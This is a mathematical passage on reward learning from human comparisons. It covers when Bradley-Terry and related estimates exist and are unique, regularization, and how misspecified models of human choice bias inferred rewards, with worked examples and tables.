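The scale of the rewards is also a convention. If the noise has scale $b$, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes $\sigma\bigl((r_A-r_B)/b\bigr)$, and doubling $b$ and all the rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the rewards can absorb $b$, and the usual formula sets $b=1$. An inferred reward gap of 2 is therefore twice the noise scale.

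Other ambiguities are not so harmless. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are

$$\ln\frac{q_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}=\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij}.$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the choice probability and $v_i$ is the reward. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ reflects how closely the person attends to the reward gap, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, a lean toward one option regardless of its reward. If the defaults are unknown, any rewards can fit the choices. Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.85. With $\beta=1$, a reward gap of 0.85 and no default would explain this, but so would a gap of $-1$, meaning that B is better, and a default of 1.85 toward A.

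For fixed multipliers, the log-odds in this model are linear in the rewards and defaults, so the likelihood is log-concave. Yet the designer could learn nothing about the rewards, even from unlimited choices. If the designer rules out defaults but lets attention vary from pair to pair, the designer can learn at most which of two compared options is better, not by how much.

Conversely, identifiability does not require log-concavity. If the designer knows the response function $F$ and it is strictly increasing, the gap between two options is $F^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the long-run share of choices. This also holds for Cauchy noise, which does not give a log-concave likelihood.

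### An option that always wins

Suppose people compare three options. A beats B four times out of four and C four times out of four, while B beats C three times out of four. With C's reward set to zero, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r_A,r_B)=-4\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}\bigr)-4\ln\bigl(1+e^{-r_A}\bigr)+3r_B-4\ln\bigl(1+e^{r_B}\bigr).$$

The first two terms come from A's eight wins, and both keep rising as $r_A$ grows. With $r_B$ held at $\ln 3$, about 1.10, the log-likelihood is $-4.12$ at $r_A=2$, $-2.54$ at 4, $-2.29$ at 6 and $-2.2501$ at 10. It approaches $-2.2493$ but does not reach it at any finite $r_A$. The function is strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum, and here it has none. A program that stops when the slope is small enough will still print a reward for A, but the number will depend on when the program stopped.

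If A and C meet a fifth time and C wins, the best fit becomes finite, with rewards of about 2.31 for A, 0.46 for B and 0 for C. The estimate for B falls from 1.10 to 0.46, even though B was in no new comparisons, because C's win over the strongest option is evidence that C is better than it looked.

The mathematician L. R. Ford gave the general condition for a single answer in 1957. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must beat some option in the other at least once. Hunter explains that this condition can fail in two ways. If nobody compared options across the two groups, there is no basis for rating one group against the other. If one group won every comparison across the split, raising all its rewards together always improves the fit.

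Ford's condition can be pictured as a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if you can follow arrows from any option to any other. Zhao and Xia use this graph to give separate conditions for a maximum to be unique and for it to exist, in the Bradley-Terry model and related models. Once one reward is fixed at zero, the likelihood is strictly log-concave if the graph is connected when you ignore the arrows' directions, so it has at most one maximum. A finite maximum exists only if Ford's condition also holds. In the original three-option example, the likelihood is strictly log-concave but has no finite maximum, because no arrow leads to A.

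A failure does not make the whole data set useless. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort pairs of options by the paths between them:

- If paths run both ways, the fitted probability is strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a path runs only one way, the fitted probability is 1 for the option at its start.
- If no path runs either way, any probability fits.

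In the example, B still beats C with a fitted probability of 3/4, and A beats both with a fitted probability of 1. The third case can arise even in a connected graph. If A and B have each beaten C but have never been compared with each other, both of their rewards go to infinity, and the gap between them can take any value.

### Why Ford's condition is enough

Ford proved his result for the Bradley-Terry model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues extended it to full rankings with other kinds of noise. They fix one reward at zero and show that the set of best fits is bounded if and only if the condition holds. Here "bounded" has to mean "nonempty and bounded", because an empty set is trivially bounded, and there is no best fit when one group always ranks above the other and extreme noise is always possible.

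The condition is necessary. If some group of options never loses to the rest, raising all the rewards in that group by the same amount makes every observed ranking at least as probable, so those rewards can increase without limit and never lower the likelihood.

For the other direction, let $K$ be the log-likelihood when all rewards are zero. A best fit has a log-likelihood of at least $K$. The likelihood is a product of probabilities, none larger than 1, so each observed ranking must have a probability of at least $e^K$ under a best fit. Suppose option $i$ beat option $j$ in some ranking. If $r_j$ were far above $r_i$, that ranking would have a probability below $e^K$, so $r_j-r_i$ can't exceed some finite number $Q$.

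Ford's condition links every option to every other by a chain of such wins. Any option must have beaten at least one other, and the two form a group. Some member of that group must have beaten an option outside it, which then joins the group, and so on until the group contains every option. With $m$ options, no chain needs more than $m-1$ steps, so no two rewards can differ by more than $(m-1)Q$. Since one reward is fixed at zero, all of them are bounded. This bound holds for every reward vector that fits at least as well as all zeros. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set reaches its maximum, so a best fit exists.

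The bound can be very loose, but the proof only requires it to be finite. In the three-option example with C's upset, there are 13 comparisons, so $e^K=2^{-13}$ and $Q$ is about 9. That allows rewards to differ by up to 18, while the largest estimated difference is 2.31.

The argument doesn't use log-concavity, so it also works for Cauchy noise, where the likelihood can have several peaks. The pattern of wins and losses ensures that the likelihood reaches its maximum at finite values, and log-concavity ensures that any local maximum is also a global one. *ChoiceRank* (2016) uses a similar two-part proof for people moving through a network. It follows the directed links to show that a maximum exists, and uses strict concavity to show that there is only one.

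Designers can choose which options to compare but not which ones win. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition can only be checked once the results are in, so it studies which true rewards and planned comparisons make the condition likely to hold. The condition can fail when options are very uneven. If A has a 0.95 probability of winning each of ten independent comparisons, it wins all ten about 60% of the time, and its estimated reward is then infinite.

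### Separation in features and tests

For reward models, giving each answer its own unrelated reward does not work. Sun and colleagues note that a typical data set has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, because each answer appears once. The comparison graph then consists of unconnected pairs with one winner in each. By contrast, they cite a public chatbot-ranking arena that had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, with an average of over 26,000 matches per model.

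Reward models avoid this problem by computing rewards from features. In the linear case, let $x$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The probability of the choice is $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$, which is logistic regression, and the weights $\theta$ must be finite. The counterpart of an option that always wins is separation, described in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984). The data are separated if some direction $v$ has $v\cdot x\ge 0$ for every comparison and $v\cdot x>0$ for at least one. Moving the weights along $v$ then makes at least one observed choice more probable and none less probable, so the fit keeps improving however far the weights move.

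Separation is complete if $v\cdot x>0$ for every comparison, and quasi-complete otherwise. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* quotes the original definition of complete separation, a vector that "correctly allocates all observations to their group". The three-option example is quasi-complete because A's wins can be predicted perfectly, but B and C each beat the other at least once.

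Having many features makes separation likely, and sometimes certain. If there are at least as many features as comparisons and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some $v$ satisfies $v\cdot x=1$ for every difference vector $x$. The data are then completely separated no matter what people chose, so even random answers would give infinite weights.

Tests have the same problem. The Rasch model treats each answer as a contest between a person and a test item, and someone who answers everything correctly gets an infinite ability estimate. *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model* (Fischer, 1981) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for finite, unique estimates. When people have answered different sets of items, the condition is again that a directed graph is connected. Dropping people with perfect or zero scores is not always enough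 to meet it. If the strong students get every easy item right and the weak students get every hard item wrong, the fit keeps improving as the estimates for the strong students and hard items rise together relative to those for the weak students and easy items. This can happen even when every student has some right and some wrong answers.

Software does not always warn the user when a maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Kosmidis (2013), in *Improved estimation in cumulative link models*, fitted a model to nine judges' ratings of the bitterness of wine on a five-point scale. The model let temperature at crushing have a different effect at each boundary between ratings. No judge gave a warm-crushed wine the lowest rating or a cold-crushed wine the highest. The program reported that it had converged, with a temperature effect of 25.10 at the lowest boundary and a standard error of 112,072.69,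 although the true estimate is infinite. Because the ratio of these two numbers is close to zero, a naive reader would conclude that temperature had no effect at that boundary, even though every lowest rating went to a cold-crushed wine.

### When prompts are not comparable

Even finite weights may not be unique. If some direction $v$ has $v\cdot x=0$ for every difference vector $x$, moving the weights along $v$ doesn't change the likelihood. The weights are therefore unique only if the difference vectors span the whole space of weights. If a feature is always the same for both answers in a pair, such as whether the prompt asks for a poem or a program, the data can't determine its weight, however many pairs there are.

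This is a special case of a larger ambiguity. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a designer can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any Bradley-Terry probability, provided people only compare answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that if people compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's. The reward model will still score both, but any difference in level between the two groups comes from the network's starting weights, its architecture and how it generalizes.

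This is often harmless. When a language model is trained to give higher-scoring answers to a fixed set of prompts, adding a constant that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which answers are best. The constant does matter if a developer discards answers that score below some threshold, or compares average scores on poems and code to decide which needs more work.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts could also fix the relative levels. Sun and colleagues recommend them for a different reason, that such pairs tend to have larger reward gaps, so people should label more of them correctly. For normally distributed rewards, they calculate that people label about 67% of pairs correctly when the standard deviation of the rewards equals the noise scale, and about 84% when the variance is ten times as large. But their theorem assumes that people judge a given gap equally reliably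 within and across prompts, which seems doubtful when the choice is between a good sonnet and a good sorting algorithm.

### What a penalty adds and what it costs

A common remedy for infinite or non-unique estimates is to maximize

$$\ell(r)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2$$

instead of $\ell(r)$, for some $\lambda>0$. Statisticians call this a ridge penalty. In Bayesian terms it is a Gaussian prior, an assumption made before seeing the data that the rewards are normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. The penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, so a concave log-likelihood becomes strongly concave and has exactly one finite maximum, whatever the data. It even settles the shift, because of all the shifted copies of a reward vector, the one that averages zero has the smallest penalty.

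The drawback is that the prior biases the estimate toward zero. In the earlier example of seven choices out of ten, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 on the reward gap $d$ moves the peak to where $7-10\sigma(d)=d$, at 0.58 instead of 0.85. With 70 choices out of 100 the peak is at 0.81, so the bias shrinks as data accumulate. With ten out of ten, the estimate is 1.63 instead of infinity.

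That last number depends heavily on the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises it from 1.63 to 2.65, but raises the estimate for seven out of ten only from 0.58 to 0.76. If the likelihood is completely flat in some direction, the prior alone determines the answer in that direction, and more data of the same kind won't change that. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that, in its own model, a prior cannot recover the rewards that comparisons leave undetermined.

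Some of the bias is useful, though, because two wins out of two can be luck. With a prior standard deviation of 1, they give an estimated gap of 0.67, less than the 0.81 for 70 wins out of 100. Without the prior, the estimated gap for two wins out of two would be infinite.

Kosmidis lists further drawbacks of ridge penalties. The estimate depends on how the designer writes the parameters. If the designer measures an answer's length in words instead of hundreds of words, the weight on length becomes a hundred times smaller and the same penalty barely shrinks it. The estimate also depends on how the designer chooses $\lambda$, and the standard hypothesis tests no longer apply. Kosmidis prefers to adjust the equations for the peak to remove the largest part of the bias in the maximum likelihood estimate. For a single pair under the Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to adding half a win to each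 side, so ten wins out of ten gives an estimate of $\ln(10.5/0.5)$, or about 3.04. In his calculations and simulations, the estimates were always finite.

The restraints on neural reward models are often less explicit. Kaufmann and colleagues note that fitting labels seen only once could in principle push the gaps to infinity, and that the network's smoothness helps prevent this. Stopping training early also limits how far the gaps can grow. When they trained a Bradley-Terry model on human comparisons of text, its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 74.2% after two passes through the data to 70.9% after three. They suspect overfitting, although the third pass slightly improved the score on a separate benchmark.

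### Log-concave posteriors

A Bayesian designer wants the full posterior, which shows how plausible each reward vector is after the data, rather than the peak alone. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A product of log-concave functions is log-concave, so a Gaussian or Laplace prior combined with a log-concave likelihood gives a log-concave posterior. A Cauchy prior can break this log-concavity, for the same reason that Cauchy noise does.

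With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has exactly one mode, or peak. The reward vectors whose posterior density exceeds any given level form a convex set, so the designer can report one connected region of plausible rewards. In the earlier grid example, by contrast, the designer saw the person move up and was left with two separate ranges of plausible rewards. The posterior for any single reward gap is also log-concave, by Prékopa's theorem, so it can't have two peaks.

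Computing averages over the posterior usually means drawing random samples from it, often with a random walk that spends more time where the density is high. If the posterior has two distant peaks, the walk can stay near one for a very long time before it reaches the other. For log-concave densities, mathematicians have proved that the number of steps a suitable random walk needs grows only polynomially with the number of unknowns. The speed of many of these methods also depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, which the designer can bound in advance for a linear Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ comparisons, feature differences of length at most $R$ and a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda$, the curvature of the negative log-posterior lies between $\lambda$ and $\lambda+nR^2/4$.

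None of this works if the prior times the likelihood has infinite total area, which can happen when the designer uses a flat prior that treats all rewards as equally plausible. After ten wins out of ten, the likelihood $\sigma(d)^{10}$ approaches 1 as $d$ grows, so the area under it is infinite and there is no posterior to sample from.

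## How far off is the inferred reward when the model of the human is wrong?

When the assumed model of the human is wrong, the rewards that best fit a person's choices may not be the person's own. Hong and colleagues proved two seemingly conflicting theorems about how large the difference can be. Under the first, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the person behaves almost exactly as the designer assumes. Under the second, if the likelihood is strongly log-concave, the squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model.

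### A tiny quirk and a large error

The first theorem shows that, for a fixed set of observed actions, the inferred reward can be far from the true one even when the KL divergence between the human process and the assumed model is arbitrarily small. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two rewards the designer considers possible, which is slightly too strong. If rewards range from 0 to 10, half the largest squared distance is 50, but a designer who infers 5 is at most 5 away from the true reward, so the squared error is at most 25. An error of half the range is always possible, though, because one end of the range is at least that far from any inferred value.

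The construction changes the person's behavior only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Suppose a person sets a dial, and the designer assumes that the setting is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around the person's reward parameter $\theta$, which lies between 0 and 10. The designer sees one setting, 2.0, and infers $\theta=2$.

Now suppose the true parameter is 10, and that people with this parameter behave as the designer assumes, except that their probability density is 1 instead of about $5\times10^{-15}$ in an interval one millionth wide around 2.0, and very slightly lower than assumed everywhere else. From a setting of 2.0, the designer infers 2.0 and is off by 8. Someone who knew about the difference would infer 10, because no other parameter gives that setting a density above 0.4.

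The quirk appears in one in a million settings, so the KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model is about 0.00003. Narrowing the interval brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the error stays at 8. If the designer has seen several settings, the same construction works with a tiny interval around each.

This construction needs a continuum of possible actions. When a person picks one of two answers, there is no interval to shrink, and noticeably raising the probability of an observed answer also noticeably raises the divergence.

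### The bound and a gap in its proof

The second theorem assumes that the human process and the assumed model are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with the same constant $c$. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that the expected squared error satisfies

$$\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

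where $D$ is the KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person faces. If a better model of the person halves $D$, it halves the bound on the squared error. Two corollaries apply this to people with false beliefs about what their actions do and to short-sighted people.

The bound is correct for unlimited data, but the proof has a gap. Write $p_\theta(a)$ for the probability that a person with rewards $\theta$ makes choice $a$, and $q_\theta(a)$ for the probability under the assumed model. A function whose curvature is at least $c$ drops by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance as you move away from its peak. With unlimited data, the average of $\ln p_\theta$ peaks at $\theta^*$ and the average of $\ln q_\theta$ peaks at $\tilde\theta$. Applying the rule to both and adding gives

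$$c\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{p_{\theta^*}(a)}{q_{\theta^*}(a)}\right]+\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{q_{\tilde\theta}(a)}{p_{\tilde\theta}(a)}\right],$$

where both averages are over the choices of a person whose rewards are $\theta^*$.

The first average is $D$. The second is taken over choices made under $\theta^*$, but the last step of the proof treats it as a KL divergence at the inferred reward $\tilde\theta$, which would average over choices made under $\tilde\theta$. The two can differ greatly, because the human process and the model may agree closely on the choices that are common under $\tilde\theta$ yet disagree by a factor of a thousand on the probability of a choice that is rare under $\tilde\theta$ and common under $\theta^*$.

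### A repair that asks nothing of the person

A shorter argument gives the same bound. Let $p$ be the person's actual choice probabilities, and let

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\left[\ln q_\theta(a)\right]$$

be the loss that maximum likelihood minimizes when data are unlimited. If $\ln q_\theta(a)$ has curvature of at least $c$ for every choice, $L$ bends upward at a rate of at least $c$ and has its lowest point at $\tilde\theta$. At $\theta^*$ it must therefore be higher by at least $\tfrac c2\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$.

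The loss also equals the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on $\theta$. So

$$\frac c2\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta)\ =\ D(p\,\|\,q_{\theta^*})-D(p\,\|\,q_{\tilde\theta})\ \le\ D(p\,\|\,q_{\theta^*}).$$

The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Multiplying by $2/c$ gives the bound.

This proof doesn't use how the person would have chosen with different rewards, so the human process doesn't have to be log-concave. Only the assumed model needs curvature, and the designer picks that model. This makes the theorem far more useful, since nobody can check how one person's choices would change across every set of rewards they might have had.

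The loss from a single Bradley-Terry comparison is flat in some directions when there are several reward parameters. The argument still holds if the average loss over all the comparisons curves upward in every direction, at least between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) apply the same identity between excess loss and KL divergence to people who plan several steps ahead. When actions have random results, the log-likelihood of a finite set of their demonstrations is generally not concave, because it depends on which results happened to occur. With unlimited data this randomness averages out, and the expected loss is convex if rewards are linear in their parameters, even though the likelihood of a single demonstration may not be log-concave. They also study a different loss that has the same minimum with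 unlimited data and stays convex with finite data.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes a related argument about a learner that cannot see the full state of the environment and has slightly wrong beliefs about the hidden part. It uses strong convexity to show that the resulting bias in the reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in those beliefs. This result limits the bias only in directions that the comparisons probe.

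### Typical and atypical data

The dial example seems to violate the repaired bound. The normal model has curvature 1 in $\theta$, so the bound on the squared error is about 0.00006, but the designer's squared error was 64.

The bound, however, concerns the data that the person would produce in the long run. A person with parameter 10 sets the dial within the tiny interval around 2.0 once in a million tries. Their average setting is 9.999992, which the designer would infer from unlimited settings. The instability theorem instead concerns data fixed in advance and a person chosen afterwards to make those data misleading, even though that person would almost never produce them.

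With finite data, the bound needs an extra term for sampling error. Even if the normal model were exactly right ($D = 0$), an estimate from a single setting would typically be off by about 1 for a parameter in the middle of the range. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for their convex loss, the squared distance between the estimate and $\tilde\theta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the model is misspecified, and it requires curvature only at $\tilde\theta$. The distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ does not shrink as $n$ grows.

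### A person who answers at random one time in ten

Suppose a person follows the Bradley-Terry model on 90% of trials and flips a coin on the other 10%. If the true reward gap between A and B is $d$, they pick A with probability

$$p=0.9\,\sigma(d)+0.05.$$

The designer fits a plain Bradley-Terry model, and with unlimited data infers the gap $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

For a true gap of 2, the model predicts that the person picks A 88.1% of the time, but they pick it only 84.3% of the time, so the designer infers a gap of 1.68. The squared error is 0.103. In the bound, $c$ is the smallest curvature at any gap up to the true one, which is $\sigma(2)(1-\sigma(2))=0.105$. The KL divergence at the true gap is 0.00636, so the bound is $2\times0.00636/0.105=0.121$. The table gives the same calculation for two other gaps.

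| True gap | Model's prediction at the true gap | Actual choices of A | Inferred gap | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 | 0.103 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 | 4.73 | 21.3 |

At gaps of 1 and 2, the bound is close to the actual error. At a gap of 5, it is more than four times too large, because the bound divides by the curvature, which has fallen to 0.0066. The actual error is also large. This person picks A at most 95% of the time, so the inferred gap can't exceed $\ln 19$, about 2.94, however much better A is.

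The repaired version of the theorem covers this person, but the original does not, because the human process is not log-concave. As the gap becomes very negative, the probability of choosing A levels off at 5%, so its logarithm is convex in that region.

More data wouldn't help the designer much, because it reduces the standard error but not the bias. At a true gap of 2, the standard error falls from about 0.27 with 100 comparisons to 0.027 with 10,000, but the bias stays at 0.32.

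The designer also wouldn't notice the error, because the model fits the observed choices perfectly at the inferred gap. The $D$ in the bound is the misfit at the true gap, which the designer doesn't know, so using the bound requires outside information about the person, such as how often they give different answers to the same easy question.

### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues also tested how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the model of the human. In gridworlds, simulated demonstrators either had false beliefs about where their moves would take them or were myopic, giving later rewards too little weight. Further experiments used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, and demonstrations from ten people. The error in the reward tended to be smaller when the assumed model diverged less from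 the demonstrator's behavior.

Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an earlier study by Chan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The study simulated many biases from behavioral psychology and found that wrong models of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model improves.

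These results are encouraging about ordinary biases, but they are weak evidence about log-concavity. If each parameter value predicts different behavior, the predictions change smoothly with the parameter, and the parameter has a limited range, then the error must go to zero as the divergence does, whether or not the likelihood is log-concave. Log-concavity adds a rate, but checking that rate requires knowing $c$, which Hong and colleagues never measured. With $c$, they could have compared each error with its bound. Plotting the log-likelihood against the parameter would also have shown directly whether it bends upward anywhere. Planning can make it bend upward, as in their own counterexample of a person in a grid who heads for the larger of two prizes.

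Each experiment also inferred only one reward parameter, so the likelihood couldn't have the flat directions that appear when different combinations of reward parameters lead to the same behavior. The most pessimistic results on this question come from those flat directions.

### When a small mistake is very costly

Those results come from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022). They consider a person who acts over many steps and collects a reward at each. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate $\gamma$, which is less than 1. The designer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that makes the assumed model reproduce the person's policy exactly. Skalse and Abate ask what this reward function has in common with the true one.

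They don't measure a distance between the two. They sort reward functions into equivalence classes and check whether the inferred one lands in the right class. One way of sorting puts two reward functions together if they have the same optimal policies. The other requires them to put all policies, good and bad, in the same order. They prove that two reward functions order all policies alike exactly when you can turn one into the other by a combination of three operations:

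- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average (they call this S'-redistribution)
- adding a reward for entering a state and taking it back, adjusted for discounting, on leaving (potential shaping)

The Boltzmann-rational model does fairly well by the looser standard. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. A person who chooses at random 10% of the time still meets both conditions.

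Under the stricter standard, the only harmless mistake in the model is one about how steady the person is. For example, suppose C is worth 0, B is worth 2 and A is worth 5 to the random answerer, and the designer has the person compare A and B each with C. The designer infers 1.68 for B and 2.82 for A, which is the right order. But a coin flip between A and C is truly worth 2.5, more than B's 2, while its value under the inferred rewards is 1.41, less than B's 1.68. The error can reverse decisions that involve risk because it shrinks large gaps more than small ones.

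Another common model, which assumes that the person always acts optimally, tolerates no misspecification by either standard. Skalse and Abate also show that, for nearly every natural model, any error, however small, in the discount rate or in the belief about what actions lead to can produce an inferred reward with the wrong optimal policies.

A wrong discount rate can have this effect. From the start, a person can go straight to the goal for a reward of 1, or go through a stopover with no reward on either leg. The designer assumes a discount rate of 0.91. Under that assumption, no behavior could reveal whether the first leg of the detour is worth 182 more and the second 200 less, because $182-0.91\times200=0$. But if the person's discount rate is really 0.90, the altered detour is worth $182-180=2$ and beats the direct route. A designer who infers the altered rewards would then recommend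 the detour to a person who prefers the direct route. If the designer had assumed 0.901, an error of only 0.001, adding 1,802 and subtracting 2,000 would have the same effect.

Wrong beliefs about dynamics cause similar trouble. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a slippery grid where someone who tries to move right ends up moving right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives $-1$ for moving right, 3 for up-right and 1 for down-right. Both average 1, so if the other directions are set up to match, a person on the slippery grid behaves identically under both. On a grid without slipping, moving right gives 1 under the first and $-1$ under the second.

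The same paper replaces the equivalence classes with a distance called STARC. STARC removes everything from each reward function that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, scales what is left to length 1, and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Any mistake in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5. If behavior changes continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small changes in behavior can produce errors up to the maximum of 1.

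### Why the two analyses disagree

Skalse and Abate criticize the earlier theorem. They argue that squared distance is a poor measure of error and that the best-fitting rewards are usually not unique. They call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition that is left mostly unexamined".

The choice of measure accounts for part of the disagreement. Suppose a person is nearly indifferent, with a reward gap of 0.01, and picks A 50.25% of the time. If that rate drops slightly, to 49.75%, the designer infers a gap of $-0.01$. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, because the inferred preference is the reverse of the true one. Doubling every reward can cause a large squared error, but the STARC distance is zero.

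Both measures are useful. STARC limits the worst loss from following the wrong reward function, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies. That suits a designer who only wants to find the best policy for one person and doesn't care about the units of reward. But a designer who must weigh this person's preference against a cost, or against someone else's preference, needs to know that this person's preference is tiny.

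Skalse and Abate agree that rewards very close to zero are unlikely, but show that fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't solve the problem. A reward function can be large overall while the part that affects decisions is tiny, because most of its size can come from potential shaping. If we instead require the part that affects decisions to be neither too small nor too large, a small enough change in behavior can cause only a small STARC error in the Boltzmann-rational model. This requirement doesn't help when the discount rate or the dynamics are wrong.

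Identifiability matters at least as much. Skalse and Abate let the reward take any value for each combination of state, action and next state. Potential shaping then changes the rewards without changing behavior, so the likelihood is flat in those directions, $c$ is zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues is infinite. An infinite bound guarantees nothing, so the two theorems are consistent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the flat directions by treating reward functions that lead to the same behavior as one. This works as long as the designer uses the reward in the setting where they learned it. The two reward functions on the slippery grid would count as one, but the best moves under them are opposite once the slipping stops.

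Restricting the possible rewards can remove the ambiguity, which is probably why the experiments with one parameter went so well. Skalse and Abate say that their negative results may not hold when the rewards are restricted. For example, if the designer knows that only one step carries a reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the restriction has to be correct, and someone who knows little about a person's preferences can rarely rule out most of the alternatives.

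The two analyses also define a small mistake differently. Hong and colleagues measure it by how far the predicted choices are from the actual ones at the true reward. By this measure, a small error in the discount rate can be a large mistake. In the earlier choice between the direct route and the detour, if the true rewards for the first and second legs of the detour are −180 and 200, the detour is worth exactly zero to a person with a discount rate of 0.90, so they take the direct route 73% of the time. A designer who assumes 0.91 values the detour at 2 and predicts that the person takes the direct route only 27% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.46, which is large for a choice between two options.

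If the legs have rewards of −0.9 and 1, the same error of 0.01 in the discount rate gives a divergence of about 0.00001. If the rewards are −1,800 and 2,000, the divergence is about 13. The error therefore has a negligible effect when the rewards traded off over time are modest, but a severe one when they are large and nearly cancel. The designer can't tell which case applies without knowing the rewards they are trying to infer.

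## How many comparisons does it take, and how much curvature is there?

The error bound in the previous section guarantees little if $c$, the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood, is close to zero. The designer also needs more comparisons when the curvature is small, because a few unusual answers can move the peak of a nearly flat log-likelihood a long way. For choices between two options, the curvature is often tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the gap between their rewards grows.

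### Strong log-concavity needs a bounded range

Suppose a person chooses among $K$ options, and the log-probability of each option has downward curvature of at least $c>0$ in every direction, for all possible rewards. Each log-probability then lies below a downward-opening parabola, so it falls toward minus infinity as the rewards move away in any direction. Far enough out, every option would have a probability below $1/K$, which is impossible because the $K$ probabilities must add up to one. So no model of choice among finitely many options is strongly log-concave over an unbounded parameter space, whatever the noise.

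The earlier example of a person setting a dial does not have this problem because the dial has infinitely many settings. As the person's parameter grows, the density at any fixed setting goes to zero, but the probability moves to higher settings.

Limiting the rewards is not enough when there are several to infer, because a single comparison adds curvature only in directions that change its own gap. With ten options and one reward fixed at zero, the designer has nine unknowns, and comparing A with B leaves eight independent directions completely flat. Mathematicians call this rank-one curvature. A single pairwise choice is therefore never strongly log-concave in more than one unknown, and the curvature has to come from the data set as a whole. If comparison $k$ is between options $i_k$ and $j_k$, with a reward gap of $g_k$, the average curvature of $n$ Bradley-Terry comparisons in direction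 $v$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sigma(g_k)\bigl(1-\sigma(g_k)\bigr)\,(v_{i_k}-v_{j_k})^2 .$$

The comparisons must link all the options together for the curvature to be positive in every direction that changes a gap between options. The amount of curvature depends on how large the gaps are and which pairs people compare.

### How fast the curvature runs out

The table gives the curvature that one Bradley-Terry comparison adds along its own gap. The last column shows how many comparisons of the same pair the designer needs, under the usual large-sample approximation, to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1.

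| Reward gap | How often the better option wins | Curvature per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

For large gaps the curvature is close to $e^{-g}$, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. The size of a large gap can be estimated only from upsets, where the worse option wins, and these are rare. At a gap of 10, an upset happens about once in 22,000 comparisons. A designer with 1,000 comparisons will most likely see none, in which case the estimate is infinite. Thurstone's model needs even more comparisons for large gaps, because its curvature falls roughly like $e^{-g^2/2}$ when $g$ is measured in standard deviations of the noise difference.

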